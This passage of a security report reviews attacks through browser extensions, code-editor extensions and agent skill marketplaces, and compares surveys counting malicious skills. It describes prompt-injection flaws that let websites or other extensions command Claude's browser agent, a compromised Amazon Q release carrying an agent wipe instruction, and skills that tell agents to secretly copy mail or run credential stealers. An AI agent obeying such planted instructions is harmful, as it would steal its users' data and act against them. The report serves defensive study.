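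### What an extension can do, and how it updates

According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a browser extension with the right permissions can read and change web pages, intercept network requests, read cookies and contact outside servers. Ad blockers and password managers need to do many of the same things, so a long list of permissions is not a reliable sign that an extension is malicious.

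According to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*, Chrome checks for new versions at startup and every few hours, and installs them when the extension is idle. Company administrators can hold an extension at a fixed version. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that an update that needs new permissions must prompt the user again. A harmful update that needs only the permissions the extension already has can therefore install without a prompt.

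Extensions usually become malicious after an attacker steals the developer's account, the developer sells the extension, or the original publisher adds harmful code to a previously clean version. In each case, the user's approval remains in effect even though the extension is no longer what they approved.

### Cyberhaven, December 2024

Cyberhaven, an American data-security company, publishes its own Chrome extension. On 24 December 2024, an attacker got into its Chrome Web Store account through a phishing e-mail. DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) reports that the victim authorised a malicious third-party application, which can give an attacker access without revealing a password. The attacker used this access to publish a malicious version of the extension.

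Three days later, Cyberhaven's chief executive reported in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* that the malicious code was active from 1:32 UTC on 25 December to 2:50 UTC on 26 December, a little over 25 hours (Ting, 2024). Cyberhaven noticed it at 23:54 on the 25th and removed the package within an hour, but the code stayed active for about two more hours after that. Chrome's update schedule may explain the delay, because a browser keeps the bad version until it next checks for a new one.

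The code could steal cookies and logged-in sessions for certain websites. Cyberhaven's first findings suggested that the targets were social media advertising and AI platforms. The company published a clean version of the extension, which browsers installed automatically, and advised customers to replace passwords and check their logs. It found no intrusion into its other systems.

Cyberhaven was one of many victims. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) relayed a count of at least 36 compromised extensions with about 2.6 million users, up from an earlier 16 extensions and 600,000 users. The user figures cover everyone who used the extensions, and the number who lost an account is unknown.

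### Extensions that changed hands

QuickLens, a Chrome extension for searching with images, had 7,000 users when it turned malicious in February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its developer had put it up for sale two days after publishing it in October 2025. The listed owner changed on 1 February, and the harmful update followed on 17 February. The extension kept its original function but also weakened website protections that restrict which scripts can run, and it regularly fetched new code from an outside server. John Tuckner of Annex Security, who analysed it, pointed out that the malicious code never appeared in the extension's own files. A reviewer reading those files would have found only the code that loaded it.

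ShotBird, a screenshot tool with 800 users from the same developer, also became malicious after changing owners. It showed a fake browser update that led Windows users to install malware. Google had given ShotBird a "Featured" badge in January 2025, a year before the sale. By March 2026, QuickLens was gone from the Chrome store but ShotBird was still there. LayerX, a browser-security company, separately investigated extensions that manipulate the browser and found from the store's records that they too had been harmless until shortly after their ownership changed.

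Small extensions are cheap to buy, but larger ones can be harmful too. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, a tool with 1.6 million installs, after researchers found it sending the domains people visited to an outside server (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader*). A month later, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) described a group of extensions that stole logins and cryptocurrency.

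### Extensions that collect conversations with chatbots

In the largest known case of this kind, the publisher of Urban VPN Proxy released an update on 9 July 2025 that copied users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots and sent them to the company's servers. The free extension, which promises privacy, had over six million Chrome users, a rating of 4.7 stars and a Featured badge. The copying continued when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

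Koi, which sells tools for checking extensions, found this in December 2025 by scanning for extensions able to read and send out AI conversations. It then found the same code in seven other listings from the same publisher in the Chrome and Edge stores. Koi's figures for the eight listings add up to about 8.03 million users. A store's user count is a better estimate of the number of people exposed than package downloads are, but some of those users never opened a chatbot, and a person with two browsers may be counted twice.

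The publisher had disclosed part of this. Its consent screen mentioned AI conversations but presented the collection as protection, while its privacy policy said it shared the prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". People who installed the extension before July never saw the new consent screen. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls such cases a grey area, because the collection is technically disclosed but far from what users expect. A Chrome store rule quoted by Koi strengthens the case against the publisher, because it forbids passing user data to data brokers and the publisher's affiliate BiScience is one. Google removed the extensions after Koi's report. The developer uploaded harmless versions in January 2026, and by March three of the extensions were back in the Chrome store, according to The Hacker News.

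Other extensions posed as AI tools from the start. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) describes two assistants that researchers caught in December 2025 taking conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The larger one had 600,000 downloads and a Featured badge. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026) reported that an extension for improving prompts, with about 100,000 users, had taken conversations from nine AI services. Unit 42 also found an extension that gave an attacker remote control of the browser. Someone setting up an agent could easily install it on purpose, because it claimed to connect agents to the browser through the Model Context Protocol.

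Google removed AI Sidebar, the smaller of the two assistants, from its store on 14 January 2026, but its operator had it back within two weeks. Netskope, a security company, reports in *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) that the new versions no longer took conversations, but that on 31 July the operator added 21 lines of code that opened an advertising link whenever the extension updated or a user removed it. Netskope detected the update on its customers' computers and reported it to Google. The extension was still in the store on 25 August, with 200,000 users.

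Netskope first reported that the clean version was released less than two weeks before the harmful one, and interpreted this as a deliberate set-up. SecurityWeek's *Extension Banned for Stealing AI Chats Returns to Chrome Store* (2026) repeats those dates, but Netskope later corrected the gap to about five and a half weeks, from 22 June to 31 July. The longer gap makes a quick trick less likely, but it also means reviewers would have to watch an extension for months after approving it. Netskope acknowledges that the harm was minor, but the same update could have carried something much worse.

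### Flaws in extensions that operate a browser

Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome can read pages, click, fill in forms and move between sites on the user's behalf. When the extension launched, Anthropic let users restrict it to certain sites and had it ask before risky actions such as purchases. Willison (2025) called this the most risk-aware approach yet but doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risks. Researchers have since found several ways for someone other than the user to give the extension instructions.

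Koi reported the first, called ShadowPrompt, to Anthropic on 26 December 2025. The extension accepted instructions from any address under claude.ai, and one of those addresses hosted an outdated CAPTCHA component from another company. A flaw in that component let any website pass instructions to Claude as if the user had typed them, and the user only had to visit the page. Koi demonstrated stealing a key to a Google account, and the agent could also have read files and sent e-mail as the user. The extension had over three million users. Anthropic released a fix on 15 January, and the CAPTCHA company repaired its component on 19 February, which also protected people with older versions of the extension.

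LayerX found a related flaw in April 2026 and called it ClaudeBleed. The extension trusted commands from the claude.ai page without checking which program had issued them, so another extension could run a script on that page and control the agent. According to CPO Magazine, the other extension needed no special permissions. This undermined the browser's permission system by letting an extension with very limited access use the powers of a much more capable one. Researchers got around Anthropic's first fix in less than a day, according to Cloud Security Alliance.

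As part of its response, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine preset tasks, so they could no longer supply their own text. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Manifold Security had found that another extension could still start those tasks by imitating a user action. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. In the default mode the user still had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran immediately. Manifold demonstrated that it could trigger the tasks, but did not demonstrate mail theft. It found that the choice of Claude model made no difference because the fault was in Anthropic's extension.

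Manifold had reported this flaw on 21 May. The Hacker News did its own inspection of the current release and found the flaw still unpatched as of 14 July. The Cloud Security Alliance has since listed ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed as closed. That listing is weak evidence that the preset tasks were fixed, because Anthropic had marked the relevant internal report as resolved before 9 June, a month before Manifold found the same code in a new release.

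Other companies' agents have had similar problems. Unit 42 reported a flaw in Chrome that let an extension with basic permissions take over the Gemini panel. Google fixed the flaw in early January 2026. In September, *How one extension hijacked 5 browsers' built-in AI* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that a single extension could take control of the assistants in Chrome, Edge and three other browsers, read files and spy through the camera. Attackers may not need an extension. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Zenity Labs used an e-mail, a calendar invitation or a link to turn five browser agents against their users, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*.

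All of these are demonstrations by researchers. They show what an attacker could have done, but they aren't evidence that anyone did it to real users.

### A browser that is already logged in

When a user signs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie that identifies the session and sends it with each later request. An agent in that browser therefore needs no password and usually no second factor, and its clicks look the same to the website as the user's own.

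Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another, so a malicious page can't read the user's mail in the next tab, even if the user is logged in. But an agent can read the malicious page, follow its instructions on the mail site, and bring private data back. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a paper on how to design such agents, explains that the usual protections work on code, while planted instructions act on the model's interpretation of language. The browser allows the agent's actions because the extension is authorised to take them.

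The risk therefore depends on which browser the agent uses. *MUZZLE* (2026), a paper on testing web agents, distinguishes agents that run as extensions from agents that come with their own browser engine. An extension shares whatever profile the user installs it in. A profile is a browser's separate store of cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend using a dedicated one.

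| | The user's own profile | A separate profile for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts the agent can use | Every account signed in there | Only those the owner signs in to for the agent |
| Extensions that could interfere | All the user's other extensions | Only those installed in that profile |
| A planted instruction on a page | Can affect any open account | Can still work, but on fewer accounts |
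| Files on the computer | Depends on the agent's other tools | The same |

A separate profile would have helped against ClaudeBleed if the hostile extension was in the user's own profile. It would not have stopped ShadowPrompt, though the attacker would have found fewer accounts. It also gives little protection if the owner signs the agent in to their main mail account or turns on synchronisation, which can copy extensions and passwords into the new profile. An agent that can run commands outside a sandbox may also be able to read the other profile's files. Still, a separate profile is easy to set up, and it works even if the model follows every planted instruction it reads.

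### Amazon Q and the Open VSX registry

Editor extensions carry a different risk because they usually run with the developer's own rights and can start other programs. Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant, has an extension for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. On 13 July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), explains that the attacker had obtained an access token and that the release process automatically included the code.

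The code added to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent and instruct it, in plain English, to produce commands for wiping the computer and the user's cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that the compromised version was released on 17 July and discovered on 23 July, after a warning from researchers. AWS then replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version.

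AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the code from running. The attacker's mistake protected users, since Amazon's own checks had let the release through. The model never received the instruction, so we don't know from this case whether it would have followed it. A month later, the attackers who compromised the Nx packages did get victims' agents to run.

Attackers could also exploit the Amazon Q plugins without a poisoned release. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that opening a malicious project could run commands from its configuration files if the user agreed to trust it. AWS fixed this in a new version of the underlying component.

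Many AI code editors get their extensions from Open VSX, a registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (Loungou, 2026) lists Cursor, Windsurf, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Antigravity among the products that use it. One fault in the registry can therefore affect several competing products.

*Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory* (Barbero, 2025) describes a flaw in the registry's automated publishing system that could have let outsiders upload extensions without permission. The flaw became known in May 2025, and the Eclipse Foundation finished fixing it on 24 June. An audit found no sign that anyone had used it, but the foundation deactivated 81 extensions as a precaution.

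That autumn, attackers took a simpler route, uploading malicious extensions with some of the publishing tokens that developers had accidentally left in public repositories (Barbero, 2025, *Open VSX security update, October 2025*). Koi reported the resulting campaign, GlassWorm, on 18 October. SecurityWeek reports nearly 36,000 downloads and explains that the attackers used special Unicode characters to hide code that steals information. The Open VSX team soon declared the attack fully contained, and it disputed the word "worm" because the malware did not spread by itself in the usual sense. The team also revoked the tokens and, according to heise online's *Open VSX*, introduced a new token format that scanners can recognise if a developer leaks one.

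GlassWorm returned within four months, on 30 January 2026, when someone took over a real developer's account and added the malware to four extensions, some of them more than two years old. Cybersecurity Help's *Supply chain attack hits Open VSX registry* reports over 22,000 downloads, but that total covers the extensions' whole history, so far fewer people may have received the malicious update. A token format that is easier to scan for does not protect against a stolen account. The Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* sets out a broader change, from removing malicious extensions after they are reported to checking extensions before publication.

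### How far the comparison with skill marketplaces holds

Liu and colleagues liken skill registries to early extension marketplaces, which let almost anyone publish. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that outsiders write both skills and extensions, a running application loads them, and they get broad access once installed. The comparison is especially useful for understanding what happens after installation.

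Like a browser extension, an agent skill keeps its approval after an update changes its contents. Li and colleagues propose tying approval to a digital fingerprint of the skill's files, so that a changed skill needs new approval. This would also flag the first harmful update after a skill is sold, which an identity check would miss because the buyer controls the publisher's genuine account. However, people who see a prompt at every update soon stop reading the prompts. Li and colleagues suggest asking only when a change passes some threshold, but the size of the change would be a bad measure, since AI Sidebar's harmful change was 21 lines long.

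A fingerprint also doesn't cover anything the add-on fetches later. QuickLens loaded its malicious code from a server, and a skill can load instructions the same way. Li and colleagues describe a test in which researchers published a skill that sent agents to an outside documentation page. After the skill passed review, the researchers changed the page without changing the skill's own files. The skill reached more than 26,000 agents.

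The lesson about permissions applies only partly to skills. The common skill format has optional fields for declaring permissions, but unlike a browser, the software that runs a skill doesn't have to enforce them. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, had stricter rules. They ran on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations they declared, and had to pass a review. Li and colleagues attribute the plugins' failure to low adoption, which they explain partly by plugins being hard to write and too limited for complex tasks. Skill marketplaces that copied those rules would face the same trade-off between strictness and adoption. Even where permissions exist, they don't prevent all misuse. Urban VPN could collect conversations using access its users had already granted.

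Compromised skills are harder to clean up than compromised browser extensions. Cyberhaven could send a clean version of its extension through the same automatic updates that had delivered the malicious one. The skill format has no way to recall copies already on users' machines, so removing a skill from a registry protects only people who haven't installed it yet.

The comparison with extensions fails for plain instructions. An extension does harm through code, which attackers can hide, but a reviewer can at least look for the functions it calls. The effect of a skill's text depends on the model that reads it, the user's request and the other tools available. A signature can prove who wrote the text but not what the author intended. Li and colleagues add that teaching a model to rank trusted instructions above untrusted text doesn't help, because an installed skill already counts as trusted.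 Isolating a skill's scripts doesn't solve this either if its text can direct the agent to use the owner's mail account. The publisher of postmark-mcp had to change the program's code to copy people's outgoing mail, but a skill could do the same with a sentence that looks like an ordinary filing rule.

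## Surveys of skill marketplaces: how many skills are malicious

Liu and colleagues examined an e-mail skill whose publisher had written plain instructions for the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address and say nothing about it to the user. Several groups have tried to count such skills. Their published shares range from 0.16% to well over 25%, mostly because they counted different things.

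In this section, "flagged" means that a skill matches a suspicious pattern, and "confirmed" means that researchers have shown it to behave maliciously.

### ClawHavoc

The first large count, dated 1 February 2026, covered ClawHub. For Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), the researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then listed and judged 341 (11.9%) malicious. Yomtov validated each finding. Of the 341, 335 used nearly identical tactics and seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

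The attackers chose names that OpenClaw users were likely to search for. Koi's largest group was 111 cryptocurrency tools, and others promised YouTube summaries, prediction-market bots, automatic updates or a link to Google Workspace. Another 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own command-line tool. (Koi's categories add up to 345, so the breakdown is approximate.)

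Most of these skills contained no malware themselves, but the prerequisites section of their documentation told the reader to first install a helper program, which was the malware. The documentation ran to 500 to 700 lines and was probably AI-written, according to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026). On Windows, the malware came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and keys to other machines. The six skills outside the campaign worked differently. One posed as a weather tool and copied the file in which the agent keeps its keys.

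This trick predates agents, and criminals have used fake set-up and repair instructions on ordinary websites for years. Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, says ClawHavoc deceived the people who read the document. Unit 42 says later skills with the same design directed the agent to follow the instructions. Both can happen, so a model that refused to run strange commands would have prevented only some of the infections.

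Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts by 5 February, many more than Koi. Two of those accounts uploaded 1,067 of the packages, or 90%. The total includes packages that the maintainers had already removed, because Antiy CERT searched ClawHub's historical repository. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* reports 28 malicious skills published from 27 to 29 January and 386 more by 2 February. These counts don't conflict, because uploads were still arriving and each group looked at a different set of skills.

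*SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, describes the 1,184 packages as "roughly 20% of listed skills", but that share is hard to trace and doesn't follow from Antiy CERT's figures. Antiy CERT reported 3,498 skills on ClawHub after the clean-up, and if the removed packages are added back, they make up about a quarter of the total. Dividing 1,184 by Koi's count of 2,857 gives 41%, but this compares packages ever uploaded with skills listed on one day. A share of 20% would require about 5,900 listed skills.

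Koi updated its count on 16 February to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled in two weeks, but their share had dropped from 11.9% to at most 7.7% because ordinary users were publishing skills even faster than attackers.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted a skill as malicious only if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, and its contents pointed to deliberate abuse rather than a bug.

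One survey collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in January 2026. It searched the scripts for patterns such as code that reads stored keys or downloads other code, and used GPT-5.2 to check the written instructions for hidden orders and attempts to override the user. These checks flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

They ran every flagged skill in an isolated container with fake keys as bait, and recorded its network traffic and file access. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, for at most 60 seconds each time. In 762 cases they saw at least one warning sign, such as a fake key leaving the container or a connection to an address the documentation didn't mention.

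Two researchers then read the logs and code of all 762 skills. They confirmed a skill only if both independently judged it at least probably malicious, which left 157, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate programs that have good reasons to behave in ways that look suspicious, such as password managers and security testing tools.

The 157 confirmed malicious skills fall mainly into two types. Liu and colleagues call 110 of them Data Thieves, which download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials. Another 16 are Agent Hijackers, which are meant to override the agent's other instructions without downloading anything. The hidden-copy e-mail skill uses this approach, as does one that posed as a safety tool for making the model truthful. Eight skills combine the two approaches, and 23 use neither. Across all 157, 84% of the harmful elements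 were in the written instruction file and 8.5% were in scripts.

One actor published 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each posed as a connection to a different brand, and all of them repeated the same 26 lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. Without that actor, the confirmed share falls to 0.07%, and at most 35 Data Thieves remain, compared with 16 Agent Hijackers. The finding that Data Thieves far outnumber Agent Hijackers therefore depends heavily on one publisher, just as Koi's 11.9% depends on one campaign.

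The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them, which the paper treats as independent confirmation that the labels were right. The removals are some evidence of that, but a registry has little reason to defend a stranger's skill against researchers who call it malware. The paper's ethics section also describes the skills as "removed or deindexed", so some may still exist in the repositories the two sites index.

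Liu and colleagues are clearly right to call 157 a lower bound, but their paper doesn't make clear how much higher the true number could be. They checked a sample of 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious. In the main text, they report that 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that the test never set off, but in an appendix they call the same skills "dormant malware". If that description is taken literally, nearly 4,000 more skills are malicious and the true share is about 4.2%, 26 times the headline figure.

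That reading is hard to believe. Only 4.9% of the sample were legitimate security tools, which would be about 200 of the 4,130, yet the main text describes most of the 605 rejected skills (more than 300) as benign. Conditional branches are also very common in programs, and one that didn't run in a minute of testing isn't necessarily an attack. The 0.16% is a lower bound for skills that misbehave quickly, and the 4.2% is better read as an upper bound for the flagged group than as an estimate.

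### Broader and narrower definitions

A month before that snapshot, some of the same researchers had surveyed the same two registries and published a far more alarming number. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. "Vulnerability" here covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that might enable harm, which the scanner couldn't reliably tell apart. A skill that doesn't specify exact versions of its dependencies counts, even if its author is honest.

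*Agent Skills in the Wild* also gives a narrower figure of 5.2% for skills in which the scanner found patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". But nobody ran those skills to see what they did, and the severity level came from a fixed list of patterns rather than a review of each skill. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, but the paper acknowledges that this counts their normal functions as weaknesses.

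The marketplaces' own labels give even higher figures. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that, in March 2026, scanners had marked as suspicious 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh (a registry run by the cloud company Vercel) and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The ClawHub figure surely overstates the share of malicious skills. Different scanners also rarely flagged the same skills, so Holzbauer and colleagues treat a flag only as a reason to look more closely.

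One survey collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. A language model then checked a random sample of the skills that two scanners had both rated high-risk, comparing each skill with the software project around it. A skill that changes server settings looks dangerous on its own but makes sense in a project for managing servers. Of 2,887 skill-repository pairs, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

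That figure is a share of the skills already flagged twice, not of all 238,180 collected. Applied to all 8,153 high-risk pairs, it would give about 42 suspicious cases, or fewer than two for every 10,000 skills collected. It also excludes ClawHub, which hosts its skills itself, so there is no surrounding project to compare them with. The study therefore can't be used to check Koi's findings about ClawHavoc.

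The method can also miss an attacker who copies a whole legitimate project and changes one file, because the skill will still fit its repository very well. To save money, the study had the model read only parts of each project. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and found them all benign, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true rate of malicious repositories of up to about 15%.

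Two studies of OpenClaw skills fall between these extremes. *ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, assessed 2,556 skills against a standard list of risks for language-model applications and found 49 likely to be malicious, or 1.9%. In its breakdown of attack mechanisms, the abstract reports that 92.4% of malicious skills disclose sensitive information. No whole number out of 49 gives that percentage, so the breakdown probably describes a larger group. Koi found a share six times as high in a collection of about the same size. The two studies may have sampled ClawHub at different points in an eventful fortnight, though the *ClawdPwned* abstract doesn't give a date.

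The security company Snyk reached a similar result. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 manually confirmed malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub. The count includes republished copies, which raises it, but the researchers ran out of time to review everything their scanner had flagged, which lowers it. Holzbauer and colleagues cite an earlier Snyk analysis of 3,984 skills, nearly all probably from ClawHub, which found that 36.8% had some security flaw and 13.4% had a critical one. If the two collections are roughly the same, the 76 confirmed malicious skills make up about 1.9%, so Snyk's figure could range from about 2% to 37% depending on whether it counted only confirmed malicious skills or every skill with a flaw.

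### Counts from later in 2026

ClawHub has grown a lot since Koi's audit. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of visible skills nearly doubled in 91 days in the first half of 2026, and that three scanners had each checked the same 61,990 of them. Nobody has published a confirmed share of malicious skills for a ClawHub collection of that size.

Unit 42's June report doesn't estimate what share of skills are malicious, though it is sometimes read as a survey. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub's new checks had failed to block. Two delivered programs that steal data from Macs, using the ClawHavoc method with new servers. Another hid malware in a file padded to 22 megabytes, larger than many scanners will open. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

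Most scanners wouldn't flag the remaining two as malware. One offered financial advice and steered every recommendation through links that paid its publisher. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token before they did. Whether the advice skill is malicious or merely dishonest depends on the definition used, which also affects every estimate of the percentage of skills that are malicious.

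The largest count comes from the antivirus company ESET, whose *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) covers about 900,000 skills scanned between March and May. ESET found 25,000 suspicious skills (2.8%) and over 3,000 malicious ones (0.33%). Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports a significant rise in malicious skills, from about 600 to over 3,000, but ESET began with only 60,000 skills. The malicious share therefore fell from about 1% to 0.33%, and the suspicious share from about 17% to 2.8%. This doesn't prove that registries became safer, since ESET may have started with the more doubtful skills.

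ESET also uses "malicious" more broadly than Liu and colleagues use "confirmed". It includes skills for simulating attacks on company networks, some of which do what their descriptions promise. ESET blocked one skill that used the owner's key to a Google model for a plausible purpose, citing the danger that its authors could later change it to send themselves the key. An antivirus product can reasonably block such a skill, but the block isn't evidence of theft.

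Most of these companies sell protection against the threat they measure. Koi ends its audit by offering its own product, and ESET promotes a skill checker. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, now lists Koi's product among its own, so agreement between Koi and Unit 42 is weaker evidence than agreement between competitors. However, Koi published the names of all 341 skills, which let others check them. Antiy CERT found the same campaign.

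### Why the shares differ

The table puts the main counts side by side.

| Source and date of data | Registry | What counted | Share | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild*, December 2025 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | Any vulnerability, including carelessness | 26.1% of 31,132 | Automated, with accuracy tested on a hand-labelled sample |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | Deliberate abuse seen in a test run | 0.16% of 98,380 | Pattern search, test run, two reviewers |
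| Koi, 1 February 2026 | ClawHub | Malicious skills on the site | 11.9% of 2,857 | A researcher validated each finding |
| Antiy CERT, to 5 February 2026 | ClawHub | Malicious packages ever uploaded | 1,184, with no matching total | Analysis of samples |
| *ClawdPwned*, early 2026 | OpenClaw skills | Likely malicious skills | 1.9% of 2,556 | Judged against a list of risks |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, early 2026 | ClawHub | Malicious skills, copies included | 76, or about 1.9% | Manual, for part of the flagged skills |
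| Marketplace scanners, cited by Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | ClawHub | Skills with a warning from a scanner | 46.8% | None |
| Holzbauer and colleagues, spring 2026 | skills.sh, SkillsDirectory, GitHub | Still suspicious beside its project | 0.52% of 2,887 flagged pairs | Model reads the project; 18 checked by hand |
| ESET, March to May 2026 | "Popular repositories" | Blocked as malicious, attack tools included | 0.33% of about 900,000 | Scanning, with closer analysis of some skills |

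The two studies of skills.rest and skillsmp.com explain most of the range, because they cover the same sites with data collected a month apart. In December, 26.1% of skills had some weakness and 5.2% had a severe one. In January, 4.4% matched a suspicious pattern, 0.8% did something suspicious when run, and two people agreed that 0.16% were malicious. The highest figure is about 160 times the lowest, but changes in the skills themselves need not explain much of that difference. The two automated counts of serious patterns, 5.2% and 4.4%, are fairly close, and the large drop comes when someone runs the skills and examines them.

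Where and when the researchers looked helps explain the gap between 0.16% and Koi's 11.9%. Definitions can't explain it, since both groups were trying to count real attacks. Antiy CERT dates the first malicious upload in ClawHavoc to 27 January and the mass uploads to 31 January. An equally careful audit of ClawHub a week earlier would have missed the whole campaign. By 5 February the maintainers had removed most of it, and the 60 packages that Antiy CERT found still available were 1.7% of those left on ClawHub. So the share of ClawHub's skills known to be malicious may have risen from near zero to over 10% and fallen back below 2% within two weeks.

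Copies also make the share of malicious skills hard to interpret. ClawHavoc's most active account uploaded 677 nearly identical packages, and counting each one measures that uploader's persistence rather than the number of attackers or the chance that a user will choose one of the packages. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) therefore reports the number of publishers (2,392) along with its 6,309 listings, and it profiles what each skill could do instead of counting malicious ones.

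The share of skills confirmed as malicious in the large indexes is probably a few in a thousand or less. ClawHub's share was much higher for a short time, and its current share is unknown. Someone who installed ten random skills from Liu and colleagues' collection would have about a 1.6% chance of getting at least one confirmed malicious skill. On ClawHub on the day of Koi's audit, the chance was about 72%. People don't choose skills at random, though, and attackers work hard to make theirs easy to find.

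### Skills altered after publication

A survey describes a skill only as it was on the day of the scan. In July 2026, an attacker exploited this limitation on skills.sh. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the case from public records.

On 2 July the attacker copied the full source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an account with a nearly identical name. The project included a set of useful skills, and by 5 July the copies, still identical to the originals, were collecting installs on skills.sh. On 6 July the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the project, and on 11 July changed a set-up document that the skills referred to. An agent that followed the new instructions would fetch and run a program that collected cloud keys, publishing tokens and other credentials and sent them out. On 11 July the skills were already eighth on the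 skills.sh trending list.

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful instruction was in a secondary file that the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip, and other skills in the family referred to that file. Skills are commonly organised this way so that the model doesn't have to read everything at once, but a reviewer who reads only the main file will miss the harmful instruction.

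Zenity Labs noticed the skills on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. The skills had been harmful for about three weeks. The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI in July, and researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. This difference is probably the best evidence that skill registries lacked the outside scrutiny package registries now get, though it comes from a single attacker.

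The installs are harder to interpret. The site's counters showed more than 1.7 million across the family, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* called them downloads in its headline. Zenity Labs cautions that installs are not unique users and that it doesn't know the number of victims. Some installs also happened before 11 July, while the files were still clean. The total is surprisingly high for a month-old imitation, given that in March only 755 of 62,219 skills on the same site had passed 1,000 installs. Li and colleagues report that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their download counts. This attacker could have done the same, but Zenity Labs doesn't report evidence of it.

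An attacker can make a skill malicious without changing its files. In the test that Li and colleagues described, researchers at the security company AIR swapped the outside page that a harmless skill relied on. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, attributes the figure of 26,000 agents to AIR. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, later examined the traces on GitHub, including the review that approved the skill, and identified which of AIR's statements only AIR's own account supports. The financial-advice skill that Unit 42 described was similar because its publisher could change the recommended products on a server at any time.

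Attackers can also take over abandoned projects. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory link to GitHub repositories instead of hosting copies, so whoever gains control of an old repository's name controls what new users receive. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven such repositories. The most popular had 2,032 downloads, but the median was 25. The researchers reserved the account names to keep attackers out and advised the sites to distribute the files directly, as ClawHub does.

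Malicious skills can also spread through copies in other people's repositories. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) relays AIR's November report of an attacker who had been offering "improved" versions of popular programming skills since July. The original account was gone, but AIR still found 487 public repositories containing the malicious files. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of a project made by other GitHub users), and 20 were real developers' projects that the attacker had altered with a stolen token. One of the skills was still listed on skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

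### Skills and victims outside the counts

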